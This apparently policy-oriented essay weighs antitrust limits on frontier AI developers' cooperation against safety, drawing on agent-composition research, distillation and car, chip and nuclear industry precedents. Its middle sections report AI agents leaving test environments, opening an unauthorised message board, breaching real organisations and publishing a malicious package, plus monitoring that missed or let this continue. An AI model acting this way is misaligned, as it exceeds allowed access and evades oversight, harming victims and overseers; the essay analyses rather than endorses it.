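Customers can combine models from different developers in a router or a team of agents by paying each developer for access. This requires no agreement between the developers, so limiting their cooperation does little to prevent it.

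### Two safe agents in an unsafe pair

Suppose one agent can read a hospital's patient records but cannot send anything outside the hospital, and another can send emails but cannot read the records. Neither agent can leak a patient's history alone, but if they can exchange messages, they can leak it together, perhaps by mistake.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest example of the problem, in which a forbidden result requires two capabilities and each of two agents has one of them. Each agent passes a safety check, but together they can reach the forbidden result. The problem cannot arise if every step towards a forbidden result needs only one earlier capability, because then one agent in the pair could reach the result alone and would fail its check.

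Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6 percent included steps that need several capabilities at once. Many of these steps are harmless, such as planning a trip that needs both a flight and a hotel. The figure therefore indicates how often separate checks could miss something, not how often combined agents do harm. Spera has a commercial interest in the subject, since a provisional patent covers the checking method.

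Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that approving agents one at a time cannot allow every safe pair of agents while forbidding every unsafe one. In their proof, a sender only transmits its number. A receiver does something forbidden if that number matches its own, and otherwise stops. Sender 1 is therefore safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1. A list that allows both pairs must include all four agents, so it also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is an unsafe pair.

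Monitoring deployed agents has a similar weakness if each company watches only its own. Two steps that look harmless separately can add up to a program that both companies would have blocked. Franco and Gershenson point out that a monitor with access to every agent's records could look for such combinations, but that the agents may belong to different parties.

A group of agents is hard to check even with a monitor that sees everything, because the group can be in so many states. If each of ten agents can be in any of a thousand states, the group can be in any of 10³⁰. Franco and Gershenson prove that, in the worst case, checking a group of agents is extremely hard even if each agent is simple enough to check completely. They do not claim that safe systems are impossible to build.

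The attack on Hugging Face shows that interaction between agents can be dangerous in practice. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board that one of them had opened. Franco and Gershenson compare the behaviour's spread to an infection. But all these agents belonged to OpenAI, so a barrier between developers would not have kept them apart. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* sees the same danger in human organisations, where good people can together make up a badly behaved corporation.

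People can also deliberately misuse combinations of models that are safe individually, as other researchers have shown.

Tomašev and colleagues favour systems of many agents, but they take these dangers seriously and propose firewalls between different kinds of work. For example, an agent that runs code could not directly call an agent with access to data. It would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. In the hospital example, a gateway between the two agents could stop the leak even if one company had built both.

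### Limited parts, interfaces and tests of the whole

The argument for building from parts holds only if each part is limited in what it can do. If one part could cause a catastrophe alone, dividing the rest of the work among several companies would add little protection. Today's frontier models are poor candidates for such parts because their developers sell them for almost every kind of task. A developer can restrict a general model's tools, data and running time, but those limits depend on the developer's security as well as on the model.

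The parts also need interfaces that specify which agents may call each other, what information may pass between them and who is responsible for the result. A common standard for connecting agents does not provide all of this. *AgentRFC* (2026) warns that security properties that hold for individual protocols can fail when a shared service connects them. For example, one protocol may pass on text without checking it, and an agent using the other may treat that text as an instruction, a problem that would not show up in an analysis of either protocol alone.

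Somebody has to test the whole system. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that agents for high-risk sectors might have to go through a sealed test environment before deployment. Such tests cannot cover every state of a large system, but they can reveal common failures that testing each part separately would miss.

Some restrictions on cooperation would make it harder to check whether agents from different developers are safe together. In Spera's method, a tester works out the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to a forbidden result, then looks for them in a joint list of what all the agents can do. For unreleased models, this list contains the kind of information that is legally risky for competitors to exchange. If developers left a capability off the list, the tester could miss a dangerous combination that includes it.

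An outside tester, like the mutual auditor described earlier, could collect the lists instead. The tester could buy access to models already on sale and run them together, if the developers' terms of use allowed it. But without the developers' help, the tester would not see the agents' internal records or what each company's monitor had missed.

| Restriction | Can customers still combine the models? | Can anyone still test the whole? |
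|---|---|---|
| Firewalls between working agents | Only through a monitored gateway | Yes, in a sealed environment |
| Ban on consolidation | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on joint development | Yes | Yes, if joint testing remains legal |
| Ban on exchanging information about capabilities | Yes | Only with incomplete information, unless an outside tester may collect it |
| Ban on joint testing | Yes | Only outsiders, without the developers' help |

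Safe parts can form an unsafe whole, which is a good reason to put barriers between working agents, including agents from the same company. But this is a weak argument for stopping developers from testing their systems together, because customers will combine the systems anyway. The case for letting developers build a system jointly is weaker, because it also depends on the parts being limited, and frontier models are not.

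## Would restrictions make dangerous systems harder to contain?

A developer can repair or switch off a model that runs on its own computers. It loses that control once copies of the model, or the results of an agent's actions, reach other people's computers. Restrictions on cooperation make this more likely if they stop developers from warning each other in time. But some kinds of cooperation can also make it more likely, by giving more people access to a model. In 2026, uncertainty about the law apparently slowed developers' joint response to the copying of their models, but there is no good evidence that it caused a dangerous system to spread.

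### Four routes beyond recall

Thieves who copy a model's weights can run the model for as long as they like, because the developer cannot delete their copy. The risk of theft grows with the number of sites that hold the weights. If each site had an independent 5 percent chance of having them stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft across three sites would be 14 percent. Joint development and handovers add sites and people with access, so a ban on them would reduce this danger. A ban on warnings between companies would increase it, because thieves who have broken into one company can try the same method on the next, and often only the first victim can describe that method.

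Distillation uses a model's answers to a very large number of questions to copy it, without breaking into the developer's systems. Toner (2026) explained to the Senate that researchers prize methods that produce good training data automatically. A strong model can supply such data in bulk. Meserole (2026) warned in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to the House, that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards.

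Developers can detect someone copying their models more easily if they share usage records. Suppose three companies each investigate any customer who sends more than a million requests a month. A copier who sends 900,000 to each company escapes notice, although the three companies together receive 2.7 million. But cooperation can also make distillation easier, because developers that pool their findings and build similar models let a copier obtain the same capability from any of them.

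A developer that chooses to release a model openly cannot recall the copies. It also can no longer monitor users or block misuse, as Just Security points out, and users can cheaply train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Because a single release is enough to spread a capability, preventing this would require every developer that has the capability to refrain from open release. An agreement among American companies would not bind a Chinese developer with a comparable model. And if developers shared their research with a partner that publishes its models, more of that research would become public.

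Agents can also act outside their test environment without copying themselves. Even after the developer stops them, the effects may remain on other people's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a malicious package that one of its models placed on a public software registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. A developer that finds a fault that lets agents act outside the test environment can tell other developers what to look for in their own records. But if developers share a test environment, one fault can release several companies' agents.

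### What developers share about distillation

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act autonomously, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), according to its *Progress Update*. The forum also planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership.

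In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

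The companies have not published a list of the data they exchange. Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can compare codes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other their customers' text. The method misses a prompt if the copier changes a single word, so the companies would also need to compare patterns of behaviour.

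Legal doubt limited these exchanges. Meserole told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Companies identify a copier by comparing records of an attack, as they already do in cybersecurity. Countering one is legally riskier because they might agree to refuse the same customers, and a customer they turned away could sue them for a group boycott, an agreement between competitors not to deal with someone. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on export controls, so an exemption from competition law would remove only part of the doubt.

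Developers have a commercial reason to stop distillation even where it poses no danger. According to the Hindustan Times, American officials estimate that distillation costs them billions of dollars a year in profit. This motive may explain why close rivals cooperate on distillation more readily than on other threats. It also gives a court reason to ask whether a joint countermeasure protects the public or just keeps out cheaper products.

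There is no public measure of what the sharing has achieved, but it has evidently not ended distillation. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable after the sharing began. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) described growing concern among American companies and officials. Developers may be able to stop direct copying fairly easily, but copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Shared lists of suspicious accounts would do little to prevent this, because the conversations come from ordinary customers.

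### When the 2026 incidents came to light

If restrictions on sharing make agents harder to contain, there should be cases where the law kept a developer from warning others about a danger it knew of. We can look for such cases among the incidents of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they already had a channel for warning each other.

Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) gives dates for the Hugging Face attack and Meta's announcement. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) covers Google's case. The other dates come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's August account of tests by outside partners (2026).

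| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| An OpenAI model breaches a website in a test by Irregular | Not published | 29 July | 4 August |
| A Meta model breaches an outside service in a test by Irregular | Not published | Not published | 5 August |
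| A Google model breaches three companies in a test by Irregular | May | End of July | 18 September |

Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so. A quick way for the two security teams to share information might have saved several days, although the attack was already over.

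Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to search its own records, which it began doing two days later. By 24 July it had found all three of its incidents, in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything either. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, the contractor whose test environment its models had used. Irregular told OpenAI two days later and Google by the end of the month. One public warning had therefore exposed breaches involving three developers' models within about ten days, which is the best evidence that warnings help developers find dangerous behaviour.

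The warning could have come much earlier. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the message board, but staff on duty let the test continue. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its April breach about eight weeks sooner. That would still have been too late to prevent the April breach and perhaps Google's in May. It might have prevented later breaches, but too few dates are public to tell.

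Competition law probably did not cause this delay. OpenAI could have stopped its own test in June without any other company's consent, but it did not. Its staff had underestimated the danger, and they could not warn anyone until they recognised it. Anthropic and Google could not have warned anyone in the spring because they did not yet know about their breaches. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of the incidents mentions competition law as an obstacle.

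Google knew about its incidents by the end of July but confirmed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to disclose them because they had caused no harm, and that it compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find faults. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, objected that the models had carried out real attacks.

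Governments could require developers to report such incidents to a public body, which would not require competitors to agree with each other. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. Developers can also voluntarily inform the government about a new capability or threat, as the Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes in an issue brief.

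Even a prompt warning may not be enough to keep models contained. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began a cybersecurity test with internet access deliberately switched on. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute's monitoring detected the activity after three days, and staff contained it within about an hour. In this case monitoring mattered more than advance warning, because people in the field already knew that agents could leave their test environments.

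### One contractor, several developers

Irregular tests the cybersecurity skills of new models for several leading developers. One of its scenarios targeted an invented company whose name happened to match a real website, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' later disclosures to this one scenario. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, so one contractor's error could affect four competitors. The Hugging Face attack was separate, because it began in OpenAI's own test environment.

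If each developer had used a different contractor, this error would probably have affected only one of them. But a shared contractor could repair the fault for everyone at once and warn each customer without any contact between competitors. Such a contractor has some of the advantages of the mutual auditor described earlier, and the same weakness if its work is faulty. Developers could reduce the danger by having a second company inspect the test environment.

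Sharing records would help developers find rare faults. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a developer with 5,000 runs would have a 39 percent chance of having at least one incident in its records. If four such developers pooled their records, the chance would be 86 percent. Somebody would still have to recognise the incident, which is difficult because records of these tests are full of simulated attacks.

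Irregular kept its customers' information confidential. On 7 August it refused to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case stayed secret for another six weeks. Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' statements. It now wants clearer arrangements for sharing information between organisations, with rules agreed in advance for evidence such as transcripts of what a model did.

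### The record of the 2015 Act

The cybersecurity exemption of 2015, mentioned earlier, is the closest precedent for an AI exemption. Congress passed it in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to protect companies that exchanged certain information about cyber threats or helped each other against them. This information typically includes the internet address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. It helps other companies block an attack but reveals almost nothing about the sender's products.

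The Act also protected companies that sent indicators to the government, and the Department of Homeland Security ran an automated exchange for sharing them. In 2020 the department's inspector general reported that the exchange had gained participants and was passing on more indicators, but that many came with too little context to be useful. In a 2024 audit, he found that the number of participants had fallen by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of indicators by more than 90 percent. One reason was that a federal agency had stopped supplying data.

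Legal protection did not change during those years, so the decline must have had other causes. Companies share information when it is useful and easy to handle, and an exemption makes it neither. But the audits are a poor test of the antitrust exemption, because they measured what passed through the government's exchange, while the exemption mainly concerned competitors that dealt with each other directly. Nobody kept a comparable count of that direct sharing. Some competitors had also cooperated without the exemption. American banks set up a joint centre for threat information in 1999, 16 years before Congress passed the Act.

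For AI, the precedent supports exempting details of attacks and suspicious accounts more strongly than it supports exempting information about what unreleased models can do.

### From slower responses to wider spread

Meserole's testimony is direct evidence that legal doubt delayed a joint response to distillation, though he speaks for companies that want the law clarified. Showing that the delay led to more copying is much harder. According to Just Security, Meserole said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. The AI Security Institute found a smaller change in cybersecurity skills, where open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

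Both trends would also appear if Chinese developers were getting better at their own research. Even if distillation explains most of the change, restrictions on cooperation are to blame only if American developers would otherwise have acted together and succeeded. The testimony gives some support to the claim that they would have acted together. The trade in recorded conversations is a reason to doubt that they would have succeeded, because copiers would still have had a source that the companies could not easily cut off.

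The link between restrictions and the spread of agents is conjecture. The persistent botnet Amodei fears could happen, but none of the incidents in the table left behind copies of a model that nobody could stop. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Earlier warnings would probably have reduced the number of organisations the agents entered. It is unknown whether warnings could stop a more capable system that was trying to spread.

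Competition law could most directly promote the spread of dangerous systems by hindering limited releases. A developer can delay copiers by first giving a new model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with a preview of its Mythos model. But if several American companies have comparable models, a copier needs access to only one of them. Just Security argues that the companies would therefore have to coordinate, which a court could treat as an output restriction. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was preparing a study of whether limited releases could rebuild part of the American lead.

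A coordinated limit would also keep new models from people who need them for defence. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that during the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face could not rely on an American model for its forensic work and used an open-weight one from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers who restricted access together would have to decide which defenders to trust before an attack began. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders only after it was attacked (OpenAI, 2026).

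## What happened when firms were barred from cooperating?

No authority has barred frontier AI developers from cooperating for long enough to show the effect, so the evidence comes from other industries. In the closest case, American carmakers greatly reduced exhaust pollution after a court order stopped them from sharing their technology. But Congress passed a strict clean-air law 14 months after the order, which probably explains most of the improvement. In economic theory, the effect of such an order depends on how easily research results spread to rivals.

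### How much leaks to rivals

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and a fraction β of the benefit leaks to the rival without payment. If a firm's research lowers its own unit cost by 10, it also lowers its rival's by 10β.

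In this kind of market, a cut in a firm's own unit cost raises its sales twice as much as an equal cut in its rival's cost lowers them. If a rival's research lowers the rival's cost by 1 and the firm's cost by β, the firm's sales change in proportion to 2β − 1. The firm therefore gains from its rival's research if β is above one half and loses if it is below.

Firms that set their research budgets together consider how their research affects each other, unlike firms that set them separately. If more than half the benefit of research goes to the other firm, they agree to do more because each firm's research helps its partner. Below half, research mainly takes sales from the partner, so they agree to do less.

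The table below applies the formulas to invented numbers. The highest price any customer would pay is 100 above the original unit cost, and *b*γ, which measures how quickly prices fall as output grows and how quickly research becomes more expensive, is 2. The middle three columns show how far each firm's own research lowers its unit cost.

| Benefit that leaks | Separate budgets | Joint budgets | Joint budgets and joint production | Effect of a ban on joint budgets |
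|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.3 | 15.9 | 18.3 | Research rises by 66% |
| 50% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 26.1 | None |
| 80% | 17.5 | 31.3 | 37.8 | Research falls by 44% |

Firms that also decide their output together, as a merged company would, do more research than firms that only share a budget, because they keep more of the gains. But they sell less than firms that cooperate only on research.

Applied to AI, the model suggests that a ban on cooperation would reduce safety research if safety findings spread easily, and would speed up capability research if developers keep it secret. In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) write that generic research tends to spread more than applied development. A method for detecting deception in any model is generic research, while the engineering that keeps thousands of chips busy during a training run is applied development.

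This inference is uncertain because some safety methods are part of a developer's secret training process, and some capabilities leak through distillation or when staff change jobs. Also, in the economic model, all research lowers the firm's costs and so earns it money. Safety research that mainly protects outsiders earns a developer much less, and two developers that planned their budgets together might agree to spend little on it.

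Cooperation can also change how much research leaks between firms. In their correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect β to be higher among partners, and to reach 1 if they share a laboratory and use all its results. In the example, two firms that guard their research well (β = 0.2) each lower their costs by 26.3 when they work separately. In a shared laboratory with β = 1, each would lower its costs by 40. So a ban on joint budgets would speed up guarded research, but a ban on a fully shared laboratory would slow it down. Gan reached the opposite conclusion about pooled findings because the developers in his model fear a catastrophe and slow down once they have no contest to win, whereas research carries no danger in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model.

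*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do joint and separate research at the same time, and finds that each kind reinforces the other. Developers that worked together on safety might therefore also make faster progress in their separate capability research.

### The carmakers' smog agreement

In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. The American carmakers responded by working together, and in July 1955 they signed an agreement to share their patents on pollution control. The federal government had encouraged this kind of cooperation, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

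In January 1969, the Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had used the cooperation to delay pollution control. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981) lists the charges. The companies had allegedly agreed not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment and to install it only on a common date, which they then postponed three times. They were also accused of agreeing to limit publicity about their research, to assess together any patent an outside inventor offered to one of them, and to give every company the best terms that any of them obtained.

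One charge concerned a device that returned unburned fuel from the crankcase to the engine. The device cost customers only $5 to $10, and carmakers fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models on. The Department of Justice claimed they could have done so a year earlier. It also claimed that executives had falsely said it was technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that carmakers had fitted the controls only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

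No court decided whether these charges were true. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), and the companies settled without admitting anything. States and cities then sued for damages and lost. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* conceded that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay. The 1966 models are the strongest sign that the companies were holding back, because once outsiders could do what the companies had called impossible, the companies did it too.

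The smog agreement resembles a pact between AI developers in some ways. A few large companies controlled the market, and most of the harm fell on people who had no say in what the companies sold. But the carmakers were accused of delaying the remedy while they kept selling the product that caused the harm, whereas developers that paused training would delay the dangerous product itself. The smog case is therefore a closer precedent for an agreement to postpone safeguards, or to adopt a common safeguard that no developer may improve on alone, than for a pause.

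### The decree and the Clean Air Act

The October 1969 settlement was a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties negotiate. It permanently banned agreements to delay pollution equipment and required the companies to give anyone a free license to the patents covered by their 1955 agreement. It also barred them for ten years from exchanging trade secrets and other unpublished technical information about the equipment, and from making most kinds of joint statement to regulators about emission standards.

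The companies could still share basic research into the causes and effects of pollution, and information about how to test equipment. They could even exchange advanced prototypes, but only for testing. The decree thus restricted cooperation on applied development but not the sharing of generic findings, which leak easily anyway.

The government argued that carmakers had little reason to compete on pollution control, because the average customer wouldn't pay more for a cleaner car. If they knew each other's progress, each could work at the pace of the industry's "laggard". A carmaker that did not fully know its rivals' progress would have to fear that one of them would make a breakthrough and persuade regulators to set a standard that only that rival could meet. The others would then have to buy licences from it. The Ninth Circuit expressly declined to say whether it agreed with this argument.

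At the end of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 1975 cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 cars. It set a similar target for nitrogen oxides for 1976 cars. For the first time, carmakers also had to guarantee that their cars would meet emission standards throughout their useful lives, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Automotive Parts Rebuilders Association*.

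According to a U.S. Senate hearing record, all four carmakers named in the 1969 suit applied to have the 1975 standards suspended, as did International Harvester. The ban on joint statements had not stopped them from making the same request separately. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave the companies an extra year but set interim limits, and most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. After further delays, the original limit on unburned fuel took effect for 1980 models, and the limit on carbon monoxide a year later. Congress loosened the target for nitrogen oxides in 1977.

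The decree was in force for only 14 months before the new law, too short a time to develop a new exhaust system. Honda, which was not a defendant, had an engine by the end of 1972 that met the law's 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, and it later licensed the design to Ford. This suggests that the law could produce a breakthrough at a company the decree did not bind.

The decree may still have made the law more effective. The government's argument depends on a regulator that can tighten the standard when one company gets ahead, and pressure from regulators was weak before 1970. If neither customers nor regulators rewarded the winner, secrecy between carmakers could hardly have made them compete on pollution control. Honda's licence is the kind of reward the government had in mind, but one case is not enough to tell how often the threat of losing to a rival changed what the American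 companies did.

The decree probably also obstructed some useful research. In 1967 Ford and the oil company Mobil had started a research programme on low-emission petrol cars, which other car and oil companies later joined. *Inter-Industry Cooperative Research and the Government* (Alpert and Holt, 1980) says the decree set the programme back because the major carmakers could no longer exchange confidential information about their devices. It concludes that a more sympathetic attitude from the Department of Justice might have served the public better. Chrysler had warned in 1969 that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. This evidence doesn't show that the decree delayed cleaner cars.

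By the late 1970s, the government had become less strict about cooperation. The Department of Justice approved agreements under which General Motors gave technical help to Chrysler and American Motors, and President Carter announced a joint research initiative with the carmakers. Even so, the department asked the court in 1978 to extend the temporary bans for another ten years. The trial judge first agreed, then changed his mind, partly because fuel economy had become more urgent, and both it and emissions control seemed to call for cooperation. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to him in 1981 because he had not examined what the parties meant when they allowed for an extension.

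That August, the department and the companies agreed to let the bans lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and in November 1981 a district court set the agreement aside because the department had skipped the legally required procedure, which includes explaining the change and inviting public comment. A year later, the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) expressly allowed lawful joint research on pollution equipment but kept in place for another five years the ban on agreements to delay it. By then the original limits on unburned fuel and carbon monoxide had taken effect, so later figures for those two pollutants are weak evidence of whether the relaxation helped.

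A similar order for AI developers would let them share basic safety research and test methods but forbid agreements to delay safeguards. It would probably achieve less than the carmakers' decree without a law like the Clean Air Act. Regulators could measure exhaust gases, so Congress could set a target in grams per mile, but nobody has an equally good measure of how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe.

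### The German carmakers' tanks

In Europe, the carmakers' cooperation was mostly legal. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen (including Audi and Porsche) worked together on a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the cooperation had brought the technology to market quickly, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021).

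The companies broke the law when they also agreed on how much AdBlue the cars would carry. In June 2009, they settled on small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres (European Commission, 2021). A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. After the agreement, each company knew that its rivals would not compete by cleaning exhaust more than the law required.

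DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Volkswagen was fined close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million, for a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. PBS's *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion* describes the case as the first in which the Commission fined companies for colluding to hold back a technology. BMW said that its tanks had been well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission had recognised this (BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*). If so, at least one member only partly followed the agreement.

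*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the damage the agreement did, using data on cars sold in Europe from 2007 to 2018, including on-road emissions tests. More than 70 percent of the diesel cars broke the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and on average they emitted three times the limit. The average tank held 16 litres and would have needed another 13 to comply. The Commission's case was about cleaning beyond the legal minimum, but many cars didn't meet that minimum.

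Carmakers saved money with small tanks, and customers got extra boot space, which Alé-Chilet and colleagues value at €231 per car. The extra pollution outweighed these gains. The net loss to society was between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion, depending on what the companies would have done without the agreement. In one scenario the whole industry would have obeyed the law, and in another it would still have broken the law, but by less. Even the lowest estimate of the loss is well above the fines.

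Alé-Chilet and colleagues also explain why companies would want to break a safety rule together. Companies share the blame if several are caught at once. A rival that also breaks the rule has a reason not to report the others. And a regulator that looks for unusually small tanks will not notice any if every company's tanks are small. All three reasons could apply to AI developers that spent too little on safety, especially if a regulator judged each one against its competitors.

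The effect of the Commission's decision is hard to measure. The agreement had ended in October 2014, a year before Volkswagen's separate scandal over software that cheated emission tests. From 2017 the EU tested new types of car on the road as well as in the laboratory. The scandal and the road tests would both have pushed carmakers to clean up their diesel cars without any action against the cartel.

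The Commission also listed the cooperation that its competition department saw no reason to pursue. The companies had developed common software for dosing AdBlue, but each adjusted it for its own cars. They had set joint quality requirements for parts of the system, but any of them could demand more. They had also standardised the filler neck and discussed future laws. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) gives similar reasons for several of these: the companies stayed free to do better, and the joint work did not seem to make the system less effective. By this reasoning, AI developers could agree on minimum safety tests if each remained free to go further. A common limit on training speed would be different, because its purpose is to stop anyone from going faster.

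### The 1984 Act and SEMATECH

In the 1980s, the United States made it easier for companies to do joint research. Japanese chipmakers were overtaking American ones, and Japan's government had organised joint research among Japanese companies. Many American executives and politicians believed that competition law kept American companies from doing the same. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave joint research legal protection, which AI developers could now use for a joint testing programme. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993.

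Companies registered more than 500 joint research ventures under the act in its first decade or so. Some of these might have gone ahead without it, since competition law had not stopped a group of American computer and chip companies from founding MCC, a large research consortium, two years before the act.

The best-known consortium was SEMATECH, which 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 to improve their manufacturing technology. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Some American chipmakers did not join, so economists could compare members with non-members.

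In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested two ideas about why companies might join SEMATECH. Members' total research spending should rise if SEMATECH committed them to research that leaks easily, which each would otherwise neglect, and fall if it let them share results and avoid duplication. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales before and after companies joined, adjusting for permanent differences between companies and for industry-wide changes. They estimated that SEMATECH lowered its members' research spending by about 9 percent, or roughly $300 million a year.

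The estimate fits the idea that members avoided duplicating research, so they may have got as much of it as before for less money. But spending figures don't measure how much research they got. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that expected to cut their spending may have been keener to do so. SEMATECH gave up its federal money in the mid-1990s and its members kept paying, which suggests that they found it worth the cost and supports Irwin and Klenow's interpretation.

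SEMATECH's members were unwilling to share their most valuable manufacturing secrets, so the consortium shifted effort from joint work on chipmaking processes to helping the suppliers of chipmaking machines, which any chipmaker could buy. This is roughly what we would expect from the 1988 model, because companies cooperated most readily on knowledge that would have reached their rivals anyway. If AI developers behaved the same way, legal protection alone would not produce the complete pool of findings in Gan's model.

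American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales by the early 1990s, but they might have done so without SEMATECH. In 1986, Japan agreed to open its market and stop selling chips below cost. The yen rose, South Korean companies took business from Japanese ones, and American companies did well in microprocessors, where Japan was weak.

SEMATECH is a useful precedent for joint development of AI capabilities because its purpose was to help companies advance faster. It also helped draw up an industry timetable for new generations of chips, and in the mid-1990s the interval between generations shrank from about three years to two. Competition between chipmakers may explain much of this change. The case gives little reason to expect AI developers to spend savings from joint research on safety. SEMATECH's members could use their savings as they liked, and faster progress in chipmaking posed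 no danger comparable to the one AI developers worry about.

### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 persuaded American nuclear operators that an accident at one company could ruin them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. No law had stopped them from cooperating before, but most had run their plants with little regard for what happened at others. An investigation found that operators at another plant had faced a similar fault 18 months before the accident, and that no clear warning had reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

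Teams from the institute, which include employees of other companies, visit each plant about every two years. They watch the staff at work, look for weaknesses and give the plant a grade. The institute keeps the grades secret from the public but shares them with the heads of all the member companies. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that this system had made the industry safer. But one of his main cases shows that peer pressure was not always enough. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company made no major changes until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the board a harsh report, and the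 company's top executives soon left.

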